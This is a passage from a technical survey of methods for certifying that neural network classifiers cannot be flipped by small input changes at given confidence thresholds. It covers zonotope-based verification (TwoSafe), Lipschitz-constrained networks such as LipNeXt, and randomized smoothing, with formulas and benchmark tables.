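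The left side is the confidence when all the other classes tie for second place, and the right side is the limit when only one other class matters. Athavale et al. used the left side to approximate the confidence and replaced the sigmoid with 35 line segments, with a maximum error of 0.005.

Apart from the small error of the line segments, the approximation is exact for two classes. For more classes, it can understate the confidence by up to

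$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}$$

which is 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold τ, one has to prove the approximated network robust at τ minus this error. For ten classes and τ = 0.9, that means 0.4, but the soundness theorem applies only where the approximate confidence exceeds one half. Athavale's group accordingly limited the method to networks with two to five outputs.

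Their test networks use tabular data to predict people's credit risk (German Credit), income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and bar exam results (Law School). They tried values of ε from 0.001 to 1 and thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. On German Credit, Marabou found flips at thresholds below 0.7 and proved that none exist above 0.75, even for large ε. A binary search found the lowest workable threshold, 0.75 to the nearest 0.05, in 45 seconds. The other three networks were robust at thresholds above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

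Those three results are weaker than they look. Adult and Law School have two classes, so the confidence never drops below 0.5, and a threshold just above 0.5 excludes only inputs very close to a decision boundary. A network can pass such a test at large ε by giving nearly every input the same class.

The softmax error is visible in the results for COMPAS, a dataset with three classes. In a related test, Marabou checked whether changing only a person's recorded ethnicity could change a confident answer. It proved that this cannot happen at confidence above 0.999 and found a counterexample whose real confidence was 0.969. Thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999 remain undecided.

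The 2024 paper describes networks of up to 50 neurons, while a 2026 paper from an overlapping group gives the largest as 15 ReLUs, perhaps because the first figure includes inputs and outputs. This was the largest size tested rather than a measured limit, but later tests suggest that the limit is not much higher. On a network with 80 ReLUs and five classes, the method either reported false counterexamples or ran for more than two hours, and on one with 500 ReLUs it ran out of memory every time. Marabou faces the same exponential growth in ReLU settings as VHAGaR, and the softmax segments add further cases for every output.

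### Following a whole range of inputs

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues presented TwoSafe, which over-approximates the network as well as the softmax. It sends the entire input range through the network at once as a zonotope, instead of trying ReLU settings. A zonotope is a set in which every value equals a fixed centre plus multiples of free variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. The values share these variables, so the set captures how they vary together.

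Their running example has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLUs and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{out} = h_1 + h_2$$

Written with free variables $s_1$ and $s_2$, the inputs are $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5 s_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5 s_2$. Adding and subtracting them is exact:

$$x_1 + x_2 = 1 + 0.5 s_1 + 0.5 s_2, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = 0.5 s_1 - 0.5 s_2$$

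The range of such an expression is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The sum of the inputs lies between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU passes it on unchanged. Their difference lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU may pass it on or output 0, and no single linear expression describes its output.

A zonotope handles this by adding a free variable for the error. For a number z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) exceeds z/2 by |z|/2, which is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. It therefore equals z/2 + 0.25 + 0.25 $s_3$ for some value of $s_3$ between −1 and 1, and the output becomes

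$$\text{out} = 1.25 + 0.75 s_1 + 0.25 s_2 + 0.25 s_3$$

This ranges from 0 to 2.5, while the network's real outputs range from 0 to 2. The linear description adds the extra 0.5. The 0.25 comes from the general rule that *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses for uncertain ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues use 0.5 in both places in their version of the example. This is still sound but widens the range to between 0 and 3.

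### Tying two inputs together

A threshold proof involves two runs of the network, and the approximation errors from both runs add up. If both copies of the example network receive the same input, their outputs are equal. But each copy has its own error variable, so subtracting one output expression from the other leaves $0.25 s_3 - 0.25 s_3'$, and the outputs appear to differ by up to 0.5.

To avoid this, TwoSafe carries a third zonotope through the layers to bound the difference between the two runs. Teuber and colleagues had developed this technique to compare a network with a pruned version of itself. Because both runs here use the same network, a layer's weights act on the difference as they act on the values, and the biases cancel. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference or reverse its sign. A difference of zero therefore stays zero through every layer.

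A robustness proof needs two inputs that differ by up to ε, whereas a pruned network receives the same input as the original. Athavale and colleagues show why the obvious ways of encoding such a pair fail, using the example of inputs between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1. If both inputs share one free variable, the proof covers only identical inputs and is unsound. If each has its own variable, they can differ by up to 1 instead of 0.1. Adding a small extra term to the second input alone lets it range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may find flips that no valid input can cause.

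Their solution, the differential halo zonotope, gives both copies a common main term and splits ε evenly between two private ones:

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45 s + 0.05 p, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45 s + 0.05 q, \qquad x - y = 0.05 p - 0.05 q$$

The variable s moves both inputs together, while p and q move each one within a small distance of the common point. A proof in Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, shows that these variables cover exactly the pairs in which both inputs lie in the allowed range and differ by at most ε.

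With the halo applied to both inputs of the example network and ε = 0.1, the true maximum change in the output is 0.2. Subtracting the two output zonotopes gives a bound of 0.7, while the separate difference zonotope gives a tighter bound of 0.3.

### Converting a probability into a margin

TwoSafe still needs a linear condition for "confidence of at least τ". It uses one that Teuber and colleagues proved. If the top class has probability at least τ, the remaining classes share at most 1 − τ, so no single rival can have more than that. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which gives

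$$\text{conf}(x) \ge \tau \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \gamma(x) \ge \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

For τ = 0.9, the margin must be at least ln 9, or about 2.20. This is necessary but not sufficient when there are more than two classes, because several rivals may each hold a share just below the limit. The lowest confidence occurs when all n − 1 rivals tie:

$$\text{conf}_{\min} = \frac{\tau}{\tau + (n-1)(1-\tau)}$$

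With ten classes and τ = 0.9, an input can meet the margin condition for 90% confidence even though the network's confidence in its answer is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 50%.

| Threshold τ | Margin required | Lowest confidence, 5 classes | Lowest confidence, 10 classes | Lowest confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
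| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

The proof is still sound because the margin condition admits every input with confidence of at least τ, along with some less confident ones. If no input that meets the condition can flip to another class, then no input with confidence of at least τ can either. But one non-robust input with a margin of 2.3 and a confidence of 0.55 is enough to prevent a proof at τ = 0.9, even if every input with confidence above 0.9 is robust.

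The new condition is simpler than the 35-segment method from 2024, and its worst-case error is never larger. For ten classes, the older method allows for an error of 0.5 at every threshold, while the new condition's error is 0.4 at a threshold of 0.9, falls to 0.07 at 0.99, and approaches 0 as the threshold approaches 1.

Because TwoSafe works with margins, a successful proof at τ = 0.9 covers every input with a margin above 2.20, even if its softmax confidence is below 0.9. An operator with access to the scores could therefore accept inputs based on their margin instead, with the same guarantee, and would accept at least as many.

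### Searching for a confident disagreement

Once the zonotopes reach the last layer, TwoSafe looks for a confident disagreement among the outputs they allow. For each pair of different classes j and k, it asks the solver Gurobi whether the free variables can take values that satisfy three sets of constraints:

$$z_j(x) - z_l(x) \ge \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} \;\text{ for all } l \ne j$$

$$z_k(y) - z_l(y) \ge \ln\frac{\tau_2}{1-\tau_2} \;\text{ for all } l \ne k$$

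$$z(x) - z(y) = d$$

Here d is the difference zonotope. Setting τ₂ = τ gives the symmetric form, and setting τ₂ = 0.5 gives the asymmetric one, where y only needs k as its top class because ln 1 = 0. The problem is a linear program with no binary variables, so a solver can handle it much faster than VHAGaR's integer program. If the constraints cannot all be satisfied for any pair of classes, no confident disagreement exists.

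The third constraint, which requires confidence, rules out many class changes. Suppose it requires j to lead k by at least 2.20 in x, and the difference zonotope shows that this lead can shrink by at most 1. The class cannot then change from j to k. Without this constraint, the lead in x could be close to zero, and almost any difference would allow the class to change. Teuber and colleagues encountered this problem when comparing pruned networks. Tracking the difference slowed down proofs that two networks always choose the same class, but it helped once they required the original network to be confident.

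If the constraints can be met, Gurobi returns a candidate pair of inputs, and TwoSafe runs both through the actual network. If they show a real violation, TwoSafe stops and reports "unsafe". Otherwise the flip may come from the over-approximation, so TwoSafe splits the problem into two smaller ones, with narrower ranges and fewer uncertain ReLUs.

TwoSafe splits the range of a free variable rather than the input range. Cutting the input range at 0.5 would be unsound because the pair 0.48 and 0.53 would belong to neither half. In the halo encoding, restricting s to negative values leaves inputs from 0 to 0.55, and restricting it to positive values leaves inputs from 0.45 to 1. These halves overlap by ε, so every permitted pair lies within at least one of them. TwoSafe can also split p or q, and it chooses the variable it estimates to have the most influence on the output.

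Splitting reduces the error from the ReLUs but not the error from the softmax condition. If the network has a fragile input with a sufficient margin and too little confidence, some piece will contain it however small the pieces become. In that case, TwoSafe keeps splitting until it runs out of time or memory, unless it finds a real violation first. It is therefore sound but not complete, and a timeout does not show that the threshold is too low.

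### Results on four networks

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on a 64-core processor with 32 GB of memory and a limit of two hours. The smallest network, with seven ReLUs, was a version of Law School, which both TwoSafe and the 2024 method verified in about two seconds or less. The other three were:

- LHC, which classifies particles at CERN's collider from 16 measurements, with 80 ReLUs and five classes;
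- ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, with five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers and five classes;
- HAR, which recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor values, with 500 ReLUs and six classes.

| Network | ε | Threshold τ | Asymmetric form | Symmetric form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 | Time limit | Time limit |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | Time limit | Time limit |
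| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | Time limit | Proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.4 s | Proved, 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | Time limit | Proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 12 s |
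| HAR | 0.001 | 0.8 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 10 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 9.8 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.4 s | Proved, 6.3 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Time limit |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | Time limit | Time limit |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | Time limit | Proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.5 s | Proved, 7.2 s |

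In three rows, TwoSafe proves only the symmetric form: LHC at 0.8, ACAS Xu at 0.6, and HAR at 0.9 with the larger ε. The asymmetric thresholds in these rows may be false, or they may be true but the verifier can't prove them. For LHC at 0.8, it is hard to tell which, because with five classes the margin condition also admits inputs with a confidence of only 0.5.

In the refuted row, HAR with ε = 0.01, TwoSafe found two inputs within ε of each other that the network puts in different classes, both with confidence above 0.6. The same pair violates the asymmetric form at 0.6, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking that form. The lowest valid threshold on this network is therefore between 0.6 and 0.9 for the symmetric form, and between 0.6 and 0.99 for the asymmetric form.

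Raising the threshold usually makes a proof faster, because fewer inputs pass it. The effect is clearest for ACAS Xu, where the symmetric proof took 168,798 splits at a threshold of 0.6 and 2,838 at 0.99. But the asymmetric proofs for LHC and HAR were slightly slower at 0.99 than at 0.9. TwoSafe proved all the HAR thresholds in the table without splitting, which explains why HAR, with 561 inputs, took seconds while ACAS Xu, with five, took nearly two hours.

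A larger ε makes proofs harder because the two runs can differ more. On HAR, every threshold from 0.6 upwards was provable at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.01, the asymmetric form was provable only at a threshold of 0.99.

The ACAS Xu proofs cover only part of the input space, with three of the five input variables confined to intervals less than 0.08 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. TwoSafe found no input in that region that reaches the required confidence, though it did find such inputs for the other networks. It checks only the centres of the zonotopes it processes, so confident inputs may exist elsewhere in the region. If there are none, the proved thresholds are correct but useless, because no input in the region would pass them. Athavale and colleagues do not report coverage for any of the four networks, so it is unclear how many real inputs would pass.

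### No image classifier among them

The experiments with TwoSafe and the 2024 method included no image classifiers, so they establish no softmax threshold for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

The HAR result is a poor guide to MNIST, although MNIST looks within reach on size alone. MNIST images have 784 pixels, 40% more than HAR has inputs, and VHAGaR's experiments included an MNIST network with 550 neurons. But the HAR network was trained with L1 regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero and has made other verification problems easier. MNIST also has ten classes, which means there are 90 ordered pairs to rule out instead of 30 and the margin condition is looser.

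The perturbations were also very small. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of the range. For a pixel between 0 and 1, the same fraction is 0.005, slightly more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The smaller ε of 0.001 is about an eighth of a step, too small a change for such a file to store. VHAGaR's L∞ experiments allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel.

The technique has had some success on images, but for a narrower task. Teuber and colleagues compared MNIST networks with pruned versions of themselves, checking that the two networks' scores stayed close when known images were changed slightly. Tracking the difference between the networks let them certify about fifteen times as many cases as they could without it. Their proofs cover only inputs near particular images, whereas the proof of a threshold has to cover the whole input space.

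A proof for ImageNet is much further from being feasible. Its 1,000 classes give 999,000 ordered pairs, and the margin condition for 99% confidence admits inputs with a confidence as low as 9%. A proof would in effect have to show that the network is robust at nearly every input with a margin of 4.6, even when its confidence is low.

For images, one can instead convert a certified margin into a probability by applying the same formula in reverse. If a margin of δ is safe, so is any softmax confidence above $1/(1+e^{-\delta})$, because an input with that confidence must have a margin of at least δ. For example, VHAGaR finds that a margin of 13 rules out a 5 by 5 black square changing the classification from 5 to 0. This margin corresponds to a softmax threshold of 0.999998.

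## Thresholds from a limit on how fast the output can change

VHAGaR and TwoSafe track an image and its altered copy through every neuron, which confines them to small networks. Two other methods, which work for networks with millions or even billions of weights, use a limit on how fast the output can change as the image changes. If the output changes slowly, a small change to the image cannot erase a clear lead for one class. Lipschitz networks have such a limit built into their layers. Randomized smoothing creates one for any network by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image. Both methods measure changes to the image by L2 distance.

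### A margin threshold for every input

A network has Lipschitz constant L if its scores never move more than L times as far as the image does:

$$\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Suppose the network predicts class i for an image x, and x′ lies within ε of x. Between x and x′, the score of i changes by a and the score of a rival class j changes by b, so the lead of i over j changes by a − b. Because $(a+b)^2$ is never negative, $(a-b)^2$ is at most $2(a^2+b^2)$, and the definition of L limits $a^2+b^2$ to $(L\varepsilon)^2$. Therefore

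$$|a-b| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

If the logit margin at x is above $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$, no perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ can change the predicted class. The proof uses nothing about x except its margin, so the result holds for every possible input. The threshold is asymmetric because a smaller margin does not imply that the prediction can be changed.

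For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a common test size, the threshold is 1.4142 × 0.1412 = 0.1997, or 0.20 after rounding up. The symmetric threshold is half as large, 0.10. Both can be computed before training, which affects only how many images pass.

Fixing L also gives margins a fixed scale, which they lacked in the networks used in VHAGaR's experiments. When L = 1, dividing an image's margin by √2 gives a distance within which its class cannot change. Multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply both the margin and L by ten, so the distance would stay the same.

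Converted like VHAGaR's margins, the threshold of 0.20 becomes a softmax threshold of 0.55, which is stricter when there are more than two classes.

The same limit can guarantee that the system keeps answering, which neither form of global robustness does. An allowed change reduces the margin by at most 0.20, so an image with a margin above 0.40 still passes the threshold after an attack.

The guarantee covers only small changes. Within an L2 distance of 36/255 (about 0.141), an attacker can change one pixel value by 36 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one step gives a distance of 0.217, which is outside the guarantee.

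### Keeping L small

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's largest singular value, and a ReLU never stretches them. The product is easy to compute but is often much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

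For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues obtained a product of around ten million. With L that large, the margin threshold for ε = 36/255 would be about two million, and no image would pass. A large margin does not protect such a network from small changes to the image. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary network classifies with a margin of 10.2, and changing the image by about 0.07 in L2 distance reduces that margin to zero. A Lipschitz network certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

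A useful network must therefore be designed to have a small L. Some designers add a penalty during training that pushes each layer towards a constant of 1. Others pass the weights through a formula that always returns a permitted matrix, or use an update rule that keeps the weights within the set of permitted matrices. Many of these designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, as does any chain of these layers.

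### Networks that can reject

Leino's group built the margin threshold into the network through its "reject" output. If $K_i$ limits how fast the score of class i can change, and j is the predicted class, the score of that output is

$$z_{\text{reject}}(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\big[\,z_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\big]$$

This adds to the strongest rival's score the most that score could rise and the most that class j's score could fall. Unless the reject score is the highest, no input change of up to ε can change the predicted class. A tighter version directly bounds how much the difference between each pair of scores can change.

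"Reject" is never the correct label in the training data, so ordinary training penalises the network whenever it rejects an image. Training can avoid this penalty by increasing the lead of the correct class or by making the network's scores change more slowly. On CIFAR-10, this training brought the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant down to 15.8. A search for the steepest change found 11.0, so the true constant lies between the two. Similar searches within ε of individual test images found an average of only 3.7. A single limit for all inputs therefore seems to set a higher threshold than is necessary for most real images.

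In principle, using a single global limit need not reduce the number of images that can be certified. Leino and colleagues proved that if limits computed separately around each image can certify a finite set of images, another classifier exists that certifies the same images with one global limit. Its output grows with distance from the decision boundary at the same rate everywhere. The proof does not show that training will produce this classifier.

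The CIFAR-10 network classified 77.0% of test images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 58.4%, while the ordinary network's was zero. A standard attack left 69.2% of the images correctly classified, so the true share of correct and robust images lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%, and certified accuracy was 95.7%. At ε = 1.58, certified accuracy dropped to 62.8%.

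### Scaling to billions of weights

Lipschitz networks stayed small for years because keeping matrices orthogonal takes a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this computation by updating the matrices directly within the set of orthogonal matrices. Each training step changes a matrix only slightly, so a short formula can replace most of the calculation. A correction after every pass through the training data removes the accumulated error.

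Hu and colleagues also had to combine information from different parts of the image. Transformers use attention for this, but attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast. Convolutions are another option, but they proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing the sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

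The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks, using figures from Leino's and Hu's groups. "Extra images" means the training data included pictures made by an image generator.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Weights | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Leino and colleagues, 2021 | – | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
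| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
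| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 has risen by 23 percentage points since 2021, and extra training images account for much of that gain. On ImageNet at the same ε, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a point despite having more than twenty times as many weights, but BRONet was trained with extra images and LipNeXt was not. LipNeXt's advantage is much clearer at ε = 1. Certified accuracy also falls quickly as ε grows, from 81.7% at 36/255 to 55.8% at 108/255 for the best CIFAR-10 network.

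These figures also limit coverage, the share of all images that a network answers. The best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 7.3% of the test images. Its coverage is 81.7% if it certifies none of those misclassified images and 89.0% if it certifies all of them. For LipNeXt on ImageNet at 36/255, the same calculation puts coverage between 41.2% and 84.2%. If LipNeXt certified every image it misclassifies, about half of its certified answers would be wrong.

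### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing places no restrictions on the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They have an ordinary network classify many noisy copies of the image and return the most common class. The guarantee applies to this new classifier rather than the base network.

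If a small change moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most of the vote stays the same. Let p be the winning class's share of the vote over all possible noisy copies. To find out how far this share can fall, Cohen and colleagues look for the base network that would lose votes fastest. It turns out to have a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change. After a change of size d, its vote share is

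$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. No other base network with the same p can do worse. The class keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which holds for every change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

A larger radius cannot be proved without more information about the base network. A slightly more general formula also uses the runner-up's share of the votes, but the standard procedure assumes that all votes not cast for the top class go to one other class.

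Solving for p turns the radius into a threshold. To rule out flips from every change smaller than r, the vote share must satisfy

$$p \ge \Phi(r/\sigma)$$

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the winning class needs about 61% of the vote, since Φ(0.28) = 0.610. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, it needs about 97.7%, since Φ(2) = 0.977. The table gives the required shares for other combinations, rounded up.

| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
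|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 71.3% | 61.1% | 55.6% |
| 0.5 | 97.8% | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 99.997% | 97.8% | 84.2% |

More noise lowers the required share but makes the copies harder to classify, even for a base network trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 37% at radius 1 with σ = 0.5. Accuracy without a certificate fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5.

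Like the margin threshold, the vote-share threshold is asymmetric and holds for every possible input. Brau and colleagues point out that the two methods share the same mathematics. For any base network, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most 1/σ times the distance the input moves, so smoothing also sets a Lipschitz limit, but from noise instead of from the weights.

### What a finite sample can certify

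Cohen and colleagues estimate the share from a sample, because the votes of all possible noisy copies cannot be counted. They first use 100 copies to guess the winning class. They then classify 100,000 new copies and compute a lower confidence bound on that class's share. With the usual error level of 0.001, the bound exceeds the true share in at most one run in a thousand on average. The procedure uses the bound in place of p and abstains if the bound is one half or less.

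An operator who compares the raw share with the threshold therefore needs to add a safety margin. For σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the exact threshold is 97.725%, but about 97.87% of copies must agree when 100,000 are used, and 99.1% when only 1,000 are used.

The sample also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound at error level α is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the largest possible radius is

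$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$$

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. A classifier that always returns the same class is robust at any distance, but this procedure would certify it only up to about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

With σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, so the standard sample cannot establish the 99.997% in the table. The summary table in the 2019 results likely contains an error. It lists σ = 0.5 for a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2, but 100,000 copies with that much noise can certify a radius of at most 1.91. The 19% probably belongs to the network with σ = 1.

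Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Finding the winning class without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit these abstentions by choosing a change that leaves the winner's share of the vote just above one half. The class stays the same, as the certificate guarantees, but the system often declines to answer.

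### Vote share is not softmax confidence

The vote share measures how often the base network chooses a class, not how confident it is in each choice. Each copy counts as one vote, whether the network gives its top class a softmax confidence of 51% or 99%. If a two-class network chose the same class for 95% of the copies, always with a confidence of 51%, the certified radius would be large despite the low confidence. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, compared softmax scores with certified radii for Cohen's networks and found very little correlation. On ImageNet, many images had low scores and large radii. A softmax threshold on the base network therefore cannot replace a vote-share threshold, although there are substitutes that take little compute and estimate where a softmax threshold should lie.

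Kumar and colleagues certify a confidence score directly. Instead of counting votes, they average the softmax score of each class over the noisy copies and predict the class with the highest average. If that average is e, a change of size d cannot reduce it below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(e) - d/\sigma\big)$$

For example, if the average is 0.9 and σ = 0.25, then after the image is changed by 0.25, the average is still at least Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61. Apart from sampling error, a system with a threshold of 0.6 on this average would still accept the image. This guarantees a minimum confidence under attack, whereas Cohen's certificate covers only the class.

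The simple formula assumes the worst case, in which the score is 1 for some copies and 0 for the rest. Kumar's group obtained a better bound by also recording how the scores are distributed. Let $p_s$ be the share of copies with a score of at least s. For score levels $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$, with $s_0 = 0$, the average after a change of size d is at least

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (s_k - s_{k-1})\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_{s_k}) - d/\sigma\big)$$

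Suppose every copy in a sample of 100,000 gets a score of 0.55. After allowing for sampling error, the simple bound guarantees an average above 0.5 only up to a distance of 0.11σ. Using the distribution of scores extends the guarantee to 1.17σ, about ten times as far. Real scores vary more, but using the distribution still noticeably raised the share of images that Kumar and colleagues could certify on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

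A second version averages the gap between the top class's softmax score and the runner-up's. If the average gap stays above zero, the predicted class cannot change. Neither version makes the score a reliable probability of being correct, because an overconfident network can have a certified score of 0.9 and be right much less than 90% of the time.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
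|---|---|---|
| Certified classifier | The network itself | The vote over noisy copies |
| Threshold for L2 changes below ε | Margin above √2·L·ε | Vote share of at least Φ(ε/σ) |
| Promise | Every input, with certainty | Every input if the exact share is known; otherwise a small chance of error per certificate |
| Cost per image | One pass through the network | Usually 100,000 passes |
| Demands on the network | A small, known L, so no ordinary attention | Good accuracy on noisy images |

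Limiting how fast the output can change makes certification take far less computation than smoothing. Leino and colleagues certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds with their network, while smoothing took over ten hours on the same images. But smoothing works with almost any architecture, and it has often certified more images. At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing's 2019 result of 37% is still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%.

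The error probability in smoothing comes from the random noise, not the choice of test images, so the guarantee does not require future images to resemble earlier ones. This differs from the guarantees that Blohm's group and Kalita and Singh obtain from samples of images. But at an error level of 0.001, a system that certifies 10,000 images may issue up to ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses. Lipschitz networks have no such sampling error, though their guarantee depends on calculating L correctly, which at least one published program failed to do.

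An operator who chooses smoothing has to deploy the vote, because the certificate does not cover the base network's answer from a single run on the clean image, even if that answer usually agrees with the vote.

### Fewer samples and newer architectures

Many images do not need 100,000 copies. If the classifier gives the first ten copies widely different labels, it may already be clear that the image will not reach the required share. The standard procedure does not allow an operator to stop early, or to draw more copies after a narrow failure, because repeated checks increase the chance of a false certificate. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every check simultaneously. One version checks the vote after 2, 4, 8 and so on copies and divides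 the permitted error among the checks. It can stop as soon as the bounds show whether the image reaches the required share, and the number of copies it needs is optimal up to a constant factor.

Voráček also replaces the usual lower bound with one that includes a random draw, which makes the bound as tight as the error level allows. This usually raises the maximum radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, a typical draw raises it from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

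*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids most of the sampling by approximating the network near the image with a linear function and calculating the effect of the noise with a formula. This makes certification nearly ten times faster. The reported certified accuracies are also much higher. For L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values, the method certifies 84.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 with one type of noise, compared with 60.4% for earlier work with the same type. The two sets of figures may not carry the same guarantee, because sampling counts the votes of the actual network, while the formula depends on how well the linear function matches it.

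*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) combines smoothing with limits on the weights. It studies a majority vote in which both the image and the network's weights receive noise, and derives a bound on the vote's error rate for new images that holds for all changes within a certified radius. Both the bound and the radius depend partly on the layers' largest singular values, which also limit L. Penalizing these values during training took little compute and improved the vote's certified robustness.

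Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, use a Lipschitz limit for the first layer of a transformer and noise for the rest. The first layer, the patch embedding, converts small squares of the image into lists of numbers. The researchers keep its largest singular value at 1, so a change to the image cannot grow as it passes through. They add the noise immediately afterwards, so the later attention layers need no limit. When they instead placed the noise after the first attention block, the network learned to ignore it, and they could not certify anything because the block has no known Lipschitz limit.

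The type of limit on the first layer also affected accuracy. An older rule for Laplace noise, designed for convolutional networks, shrank the image signal to about 4% of the noise level, and accuracy fell to chance. Limiting the largest singular value instead made the networks trainable, but it required a different proof because the original certificate for Laplace noise relied on the older rule. Training on attacked images raised certified accuracy further on CIFAR-10 and two other small-image datasets.

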